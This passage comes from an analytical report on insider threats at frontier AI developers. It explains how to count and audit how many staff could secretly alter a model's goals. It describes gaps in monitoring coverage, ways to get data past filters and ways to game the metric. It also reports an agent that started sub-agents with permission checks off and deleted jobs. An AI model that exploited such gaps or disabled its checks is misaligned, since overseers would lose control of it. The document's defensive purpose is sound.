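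New signatures come last because they add work to every change. Suppose a developer makes 200 relevant changes a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Each extra signature then takes 50 hours of skilled work a week, and reviewers under that load tend to skim. But when a route has just two permissions, only another signature can raise its threshold above two. The developer should therefore save new signatures for short routes and rare, important steps.

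### Absent staff and their deputies

All these measures make it more likely that work will stop because somebody is ill. After Hurricane Katrina, access-control researchers began to study the opposite requirement, that enough people must always be able to finish a task. In *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, Li, Tripunitara and Wang write this requirement as rp⟨*P*, *s*, *d*, *t*⟩, where *P* is the set of permissions the task needs. If any *s* people are away, the remaining staff must still include *d* separate teams, each made up of at most *t* people who together hold all the permissions in *P*.

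Their example is an office of five people in which releasing funds takes three permissions: endorsing the request, issuing the cheque and logging it. The office can lose any two people and still release funds, but it cannot lose all three people who can endorse. When one team of any size is enough, it is simple to check whether the office can lose any *s* people, because every permission must have more than *s* holders. Li and colleagues call the smallest number of holders for any permission the tolerance bound. The general problem, with several teams and a limit on their size, is computationally hard.

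Resiliency policies can contradict a collusion threshold. A threshold of *k* means that no group smaller than *k* can complete the route, while a resiliency policy requires that some group of at most *t* can, so both can hold only if *t* is at least *k*. If the policy requires *d* independent teams to remain after *s* people leave, the developer needs at least *s* + *dk* people, because each team must contain at least *k*. For example, keeping two independent teams after one absence, with a threshold of three, takes at least seven people. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* examines the wider question of whether any assignment of permissions can meet all of an organisation's rules at once. Sometimes none can, so this is worth checking before changing anyone's job description.

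Organizations usually cover absences by appointing deputies, and each deputy is another person a plotter could recruit. In the earlier example with three duties, four holders each and 1% of people corruptible, the chance that a full set of conspirators exists was about 6 in 100,000. With ten holders per duty, the threshold is still three, but the number of possible sets grows from 64 to 1,000 and the chance rises to about 9 in 10,000.

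Who the deputies are matters more than their number. After the invented developer limits everyone to one duty on route 1, Ana, Gus and Fay each hold a duty that nobody else can perform, so the absence of any one of them can halt a release. If Ana learns to launch runs for Gus, Gus releases models for Fay, and Fay writes data for Ana, work can continue when any one of them is away. But any two of them can now do all three jobs, so the route needs only four people instead of five. The chance that a corruptible group exists rises about 300 times, again assuming 1% are corruptible. Hiring three new people as deputies instead would keep the route at five people and raise the chance only about eightfold.

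For signatures, a shared pool is often better than deputies. If approval needs signatures from any three of five qualified people, the threshold is three and work can continue with two people absent. The chance that at least three of the five are corruptible is about 1 in 100,000. Three separate duties with three holders each would also allow for two absences, but would need nine people and carry a risk of about 2.6 in 100,000. The pool works only where all five can judge the same question, so it suits approving final weights better than a chain of specialised jobs.

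Noor is the hardest person to replace. If she is away, nothing that needs her signature can go ahead, and Lee will press for a stand-in. If Lee chooses the stand-in, the executive-level threshold would fall back to one. The board therefore has to name her deputy in advance and give the deputy the same protection from dismissal that she has.

A deputy who has access only when the usual holder is away adds less risk than one who always has it. But whoever activates the deputy's access gains a new power over permissions, and plotters can wait until an honest reviewer goes on holiday. Absences can also help expose wrongdoing. Many banks make staff in sensitive posts take two weeks off in a row, because whoever covers the job may discover a fraud that needs daily attention.

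### Emergency access

At three in the morning there may be only one engineer on duty. In a resiliency policy, *t* is then one, and if that engineer is allowed to do everything, the collusion threshold cannot be higher than one.

An emergency rarely requires full access. The engineer may need to shut down a model, restore the last approved version or cut off a stolen account. None of these installs new goals, provided the earlier version was sound. An emergency account can therefore let one person take these steps without letting them write training data, load unapproved weights or grant access. Any other action can wait until a second person is available.

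Some developers will still want an unrestricted account for disasters nobody foresaw. Such an account doesn't have to lower the threshold, because the definition counts only covert changes. A lone plotter gains little from the account if every use immediately alerts people in several teams, the user can't switch off the alert, and someone can reverse the changes before they do harm. This protection weakens with frequent use, because people learn to ignore alerts they see often. Any report of the threshold should therefore include the number of emergency uses and the share that someone outside the team later reviewed.

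### Slower research and narrower knowledge

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the security measures they recommend greatly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. Researchers run many experiments that will never become products, and it would be unreasonable to have two teams review each one. A developer can exempt experiments if nothing from them can reach a released or internally used model without full review. The exemption is dangerous if a researcher can later promote an experimental dataset or checkpoint without anyone examining how it was made.

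Stricter separation slows work more. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for the company, that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to deploy systems that run models in isolated environments soon.

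Dividing knowledge is riskier than dividing powers. Banerjee and Aarne warned that separating the teams that build data filters can concentrate knowledge in a few people. It can also hide sabotage from the engineers themselves. An engineer who sees only one filter can't tell that a change to it opens a gap in the next, so someone who could have exposed the plot ends up unknowingly helping it. Separating the teams may therefore lower the collusion threshold, even though it was meant to raise it.

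To prevent theft of a model, a developer wants few people to see the weights, but to prevent secret changes it wants many people to see what changed and why. It can partly meet both needs by letting only a few people alter training data and many read the record of changes. Data filters are an exception, because an insider who can study them can design data that gets past them. For filters, a small group of reviewers from several teams, each of whom sees the whole pipeline, is probably safer than full openness or strictly limiting each person to one part.

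### What developers say they require

Anthropic has published the most detail, and its controls are mainly meant to prevent theft. Its October 2024 plan included multi-party authorisation for weights, mandatory review of production code, and mandatory security-team review of infrastructure changes. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a package of safeguards for its more dangerous models, it listed two-party authorisation and change-management procedures among the security measures. It said these were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers.

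In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security must withstand. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders and says that no leading developer can yet defend against them. The report lists ten controls, including two-party approval for access to weights but not for changes to training data.

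OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post on its research infrastructure that access to storage holding model weights required approval from several people. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, requires safeguards to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". They also cite Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, but the passage concerns models that might undermine human control rather than staff who tamper with a model. Google's multi-party approval for changes to its live systems is more relevant to tampering by staff, though it is a general engineering practice.

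A control that stops thieves from getting an enormous file out of the building may do little against tampering, which doesn't require taking anything out.

| Control | Against theft of the weights | Against a secret change of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval for access to weights | A thief needs an accomplice | Helps only if it covers writing as well as reading, and doesn't protect training data |
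| Limits on outbound data | Slow down the copying of large files | No effect |
| Approved software only | Blocks many of a thief's tools | Little effect, since ordinary tools can edit data |
| Code review by a second person | May catch code that leaks the weights | Protects training code, but not data stored elsewhere |
| Checks on which weights produced an output | Little effect | Catch a swapped model, but not a loyalty trained into the official one |
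| Central logs | Can reveal unusual copying | Can reveal unusual edits, if the logs cover them |

Anthropic has a working prototype of the fifth control, which checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic. The signatures have so far caught one rare and harmless fault. The control closes part of the stored-weights route but not the data route.

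Outside standards have similar gaps. RAND's report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each is meant to stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Insiders such as disgruntled employees appear at level 3. A developer that reaches level 4 has strong protection against theft, but the level doesn't measure how many people it takes to alter a training set.

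SLSA, an open standard for software supply-chain security, is closer to a collusion threshold. At the highest level of its standard for source code, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch (the official copy of the code). This guarantees that secretly changing a model's goals through the training code takes at least two people, as long as nobody can switch off the rule alone. The rule doesn't require the two people to come from different teams, and it covers datasets and weights only if the developer manages them the same way as code. Anthropic's 2024 plan mentioned SLSA as a framework for building and deploying software.

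The most ambitious published statement is a recommendation in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It applies once AI can replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up progress. A developer should then be able to argue strongly that even the insiders with the most access could do little to bring about a catastrophe, including by modifying models without authorization. The policy expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", which matches the target for a leadership faction. But the recommendation is part of a set for the whole industry that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone, and it doesn't specify a number of people.

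### Recalculating from live permissions

A threshold describes the developer on the day it is calculated. If staff change jobs or someone adds a temporary exception, the number may be wrong six months later. The assessor should therefore calculate it from what the systems currently allow rather than from the policy.

Anthropic's own reports show how far practice can differ from policy. From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from the outside contractors who supply human feedback ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web covered the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs contained no sign of the problem. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The incident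 did not involve changing a model's goals, but a review requirement could lapse in the same way, and an assessor who read only the policy would still count the reviewer toward the threshold.

The live records have to cover automated accounts and AI agents as well as people. In another incident from the August report, old instructions led an employee's agent to start further agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this because no monitoring covered those agents.

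### Comparing the rules with what people did

Logs show who actually changed the model, which may differ from what the permission records suggest. Suppose the invented developer examines its last 1,000 changes to the model's instructions. In 960 of them one person wrote the change and another approved it, in 30 someone used the emergency account, and 10 have no approval on record. The threshold on paper is two, but one person may have been enough to make 40 of the changes.

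Starting with the finished model is safer than starting with the log. The assessor lists every dataset, piece of code and set of weights that went into the model, then looks for the approval of each. This reveals items that have no approval, while reading the log shows only the events it recorded. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording who approved each release, what tests took place, how the model should behave and every transformation of the training data. They suggest write-once storage, which nobody can alter later. Without it, an administrator like Gus could make a change and then remove the evidence.

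Logs can also reveal patterns that no single entry would. Two people may approve nearly all of each other's changes, or a reviewer may always approve one author's changes within a minute. Innocent explanations are common, since people who work on the same system often review each other's work. Such patterns justify rechecking the changes, but not accusing anyone.

By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs that insiders, attackers or AI models have manipulated training. This would come closer to measuring tampering than anything else in the developers' documents discussed here, but its value will depend on coverage. According to ai.rud.is, the company's monitors for internal AI use examined all of the extended-thinking output from common agent tools, but only 0.2% of some other traffic that involved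 tools. At that rate, an agent could make about 350 requests before there was an even chance that the monitor had examined at least one. The count should also include permission to change the instructions of the AI that searches the records.

A developer may also be tempted to drop a check that never finds anything. Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The review found nothing that existing processes had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Stopping makes sense if the aim is to find common mistakes. But a clean sample is weak evidence about whether anyone tampered with the data, because it would probably not include a few hundred doctored examples. Planting test examples would have shown whether the review could find them.

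### After a reorganisation

Some changes lower the threshold without changing anyone's permissions. If Jun leaves and Kim takes over his team, the same people still sign the same forms, but every pair who could change the model's instructions now works for Kim. The team-level threshold on that route falls from two to one, and no security system raises an alarm because nobody's access has changed.

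The developer can guard against this by linking the calculation to its staff records and running it before a change takes effect. The calculation should run when someone joins, leaves or changes manager, when two teams merge, when a supplier changes hands, and when an AI agent gains a new permission. If the result is below the target, someone outside the affected teams has to approve the change or name a new signatory first. The system must also keep a record of what people could do in their old jobs, as Ben's move showed.

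Delaney and colleagues propose a timetable for risk reports that would suit these changes. A developer would report to the regulator every three months, and within 14 days if something undermined its earlier argument that using a model internally was safe. They count an increase in an insider's opportunity to do harm as undermining that argument, so merging two review teams could require a 14-day report, though few managers would think of a merger as a safety event.

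### Letting an outsider repeat the count

An outside assessor who receives just a spreadsheet can check only the arithmetic. To check the collusion threshold itself, they need records exported directly from the permission system while they watch, the developer's list of routes for secretly changing the model's goals, and the freedom to ask engineers how work gets done when people are in a hurry. They should also list routes of their own before they see the developer's list, because people are less likely to search for missing routes once they have seen a list that looks complete.

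A practical test is more convincing than a second calculation. The assessor can take the smallest group that supposedly can't complete a route, ask its members to make a harmless change, and see how far they get. Delaney and colleagues observe that arguments based on access controls are strongest when developers regularly test the controls against people trying to get round them. They add that a breach should reduce confidence in assurances that looked adequate on paper.

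Anthropic already has part of what an outside count would need. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one next time.

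### How a developer could cheat

Once customers or regulators care about a number, a developer has a reason to improve the number rather than the security behind it. The simplest way is to stop looking for routes. A company could also split one approval into three forms that nobody reads, or remove a few permissions for the audit and restore them the next day.

Some ways of making the threshold look higher are harder to recognise. A company can move a power from an engineer to an automated account, which takes the engineer off the list of people who hold that power, even though the engineer may still control the account. It can also count more people as witnesses by assuming that the change must stay hidden for a long time, or that every signatory would recognise tampering.

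Auditors can deal with the temporary removals by choosing random audit dates or by counting every permission a person held during the period. To address the other problems, a developer should publish its definitions along with its result: which change it considered, how long the change had to stay hidden, whether it counted suppliers, and how it decided that reviewers would notice. It should also report the numbers of people, teams and executive-level groups separately, because inflating all three at once is difficult.

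If a manager's bonus depends on the threshold, the manager has a reason to discourage staff from reporting new routes that would lower it. The developer can reward staff who report these routes, and a regulator can treat a well-explained drop in the threshold as better evidence of honesty than a number that never changes. A legal minimum of three people would also risk discouraging reports, unless companies that reported new routes had time to close them without a penalty.

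### What to publish and what to keep confidential

A full calculation lists the groups of people who could change the model, so an intelligence service that obtained it would know whom to recruit and how many of them it needed. The number alone can also help an attacker if it shows that one person is enough.

Anthropic has redacted similar material. Its August risk report withholds caveats about six of the ten security controls and doesn't identify the six. The public version of its roadmap is also redacted, but the board, the trust and all full-time employees can read the complete text. This keeps the information from outsiders but gives it to any employee who might misuse it. That may be acceptable for a general roadmap, since employees can't object to weaknesses they don't know about, but far fewer people should be able to read a list of the smallest groups able to complete a route.

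Delaney and colleagues would put the confidential evidence for regulators in a separate annex, which they compare to penetration test results because companies rarely publish those. The annex should include the strongest arguments against the developer's own conclusion and explain any evidence it leaves out. The law doesn't yet demand this much. Delaney and colleagues point out that the statutes in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the European AI Office.

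The public report could sensibly give the three thresholds, the definitions, the date and the name of the outside assessor. The annex would hold the routes, the number of people with each permission, the smallest groups by job title, the results of reviewer tests and the record of emergency access. Employees' names could stay at the developer's offices, where an inspector could read them without taking a copy. Otherwise the regulator would hold a list of the employees at every major AI company who would be most useful to conspirators, and its own staff would become a collusion risk.

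Confidentiality also prevents the public from checking the calculation, so the arrangement depends on the regulator having staff who can follow it. Who writes the annex matters too, because if Lee approves the final text, the route through Lee is the one most likely to be missing. The outside assessor should therefore send their findings directly to the regulator at the same time as to the company.
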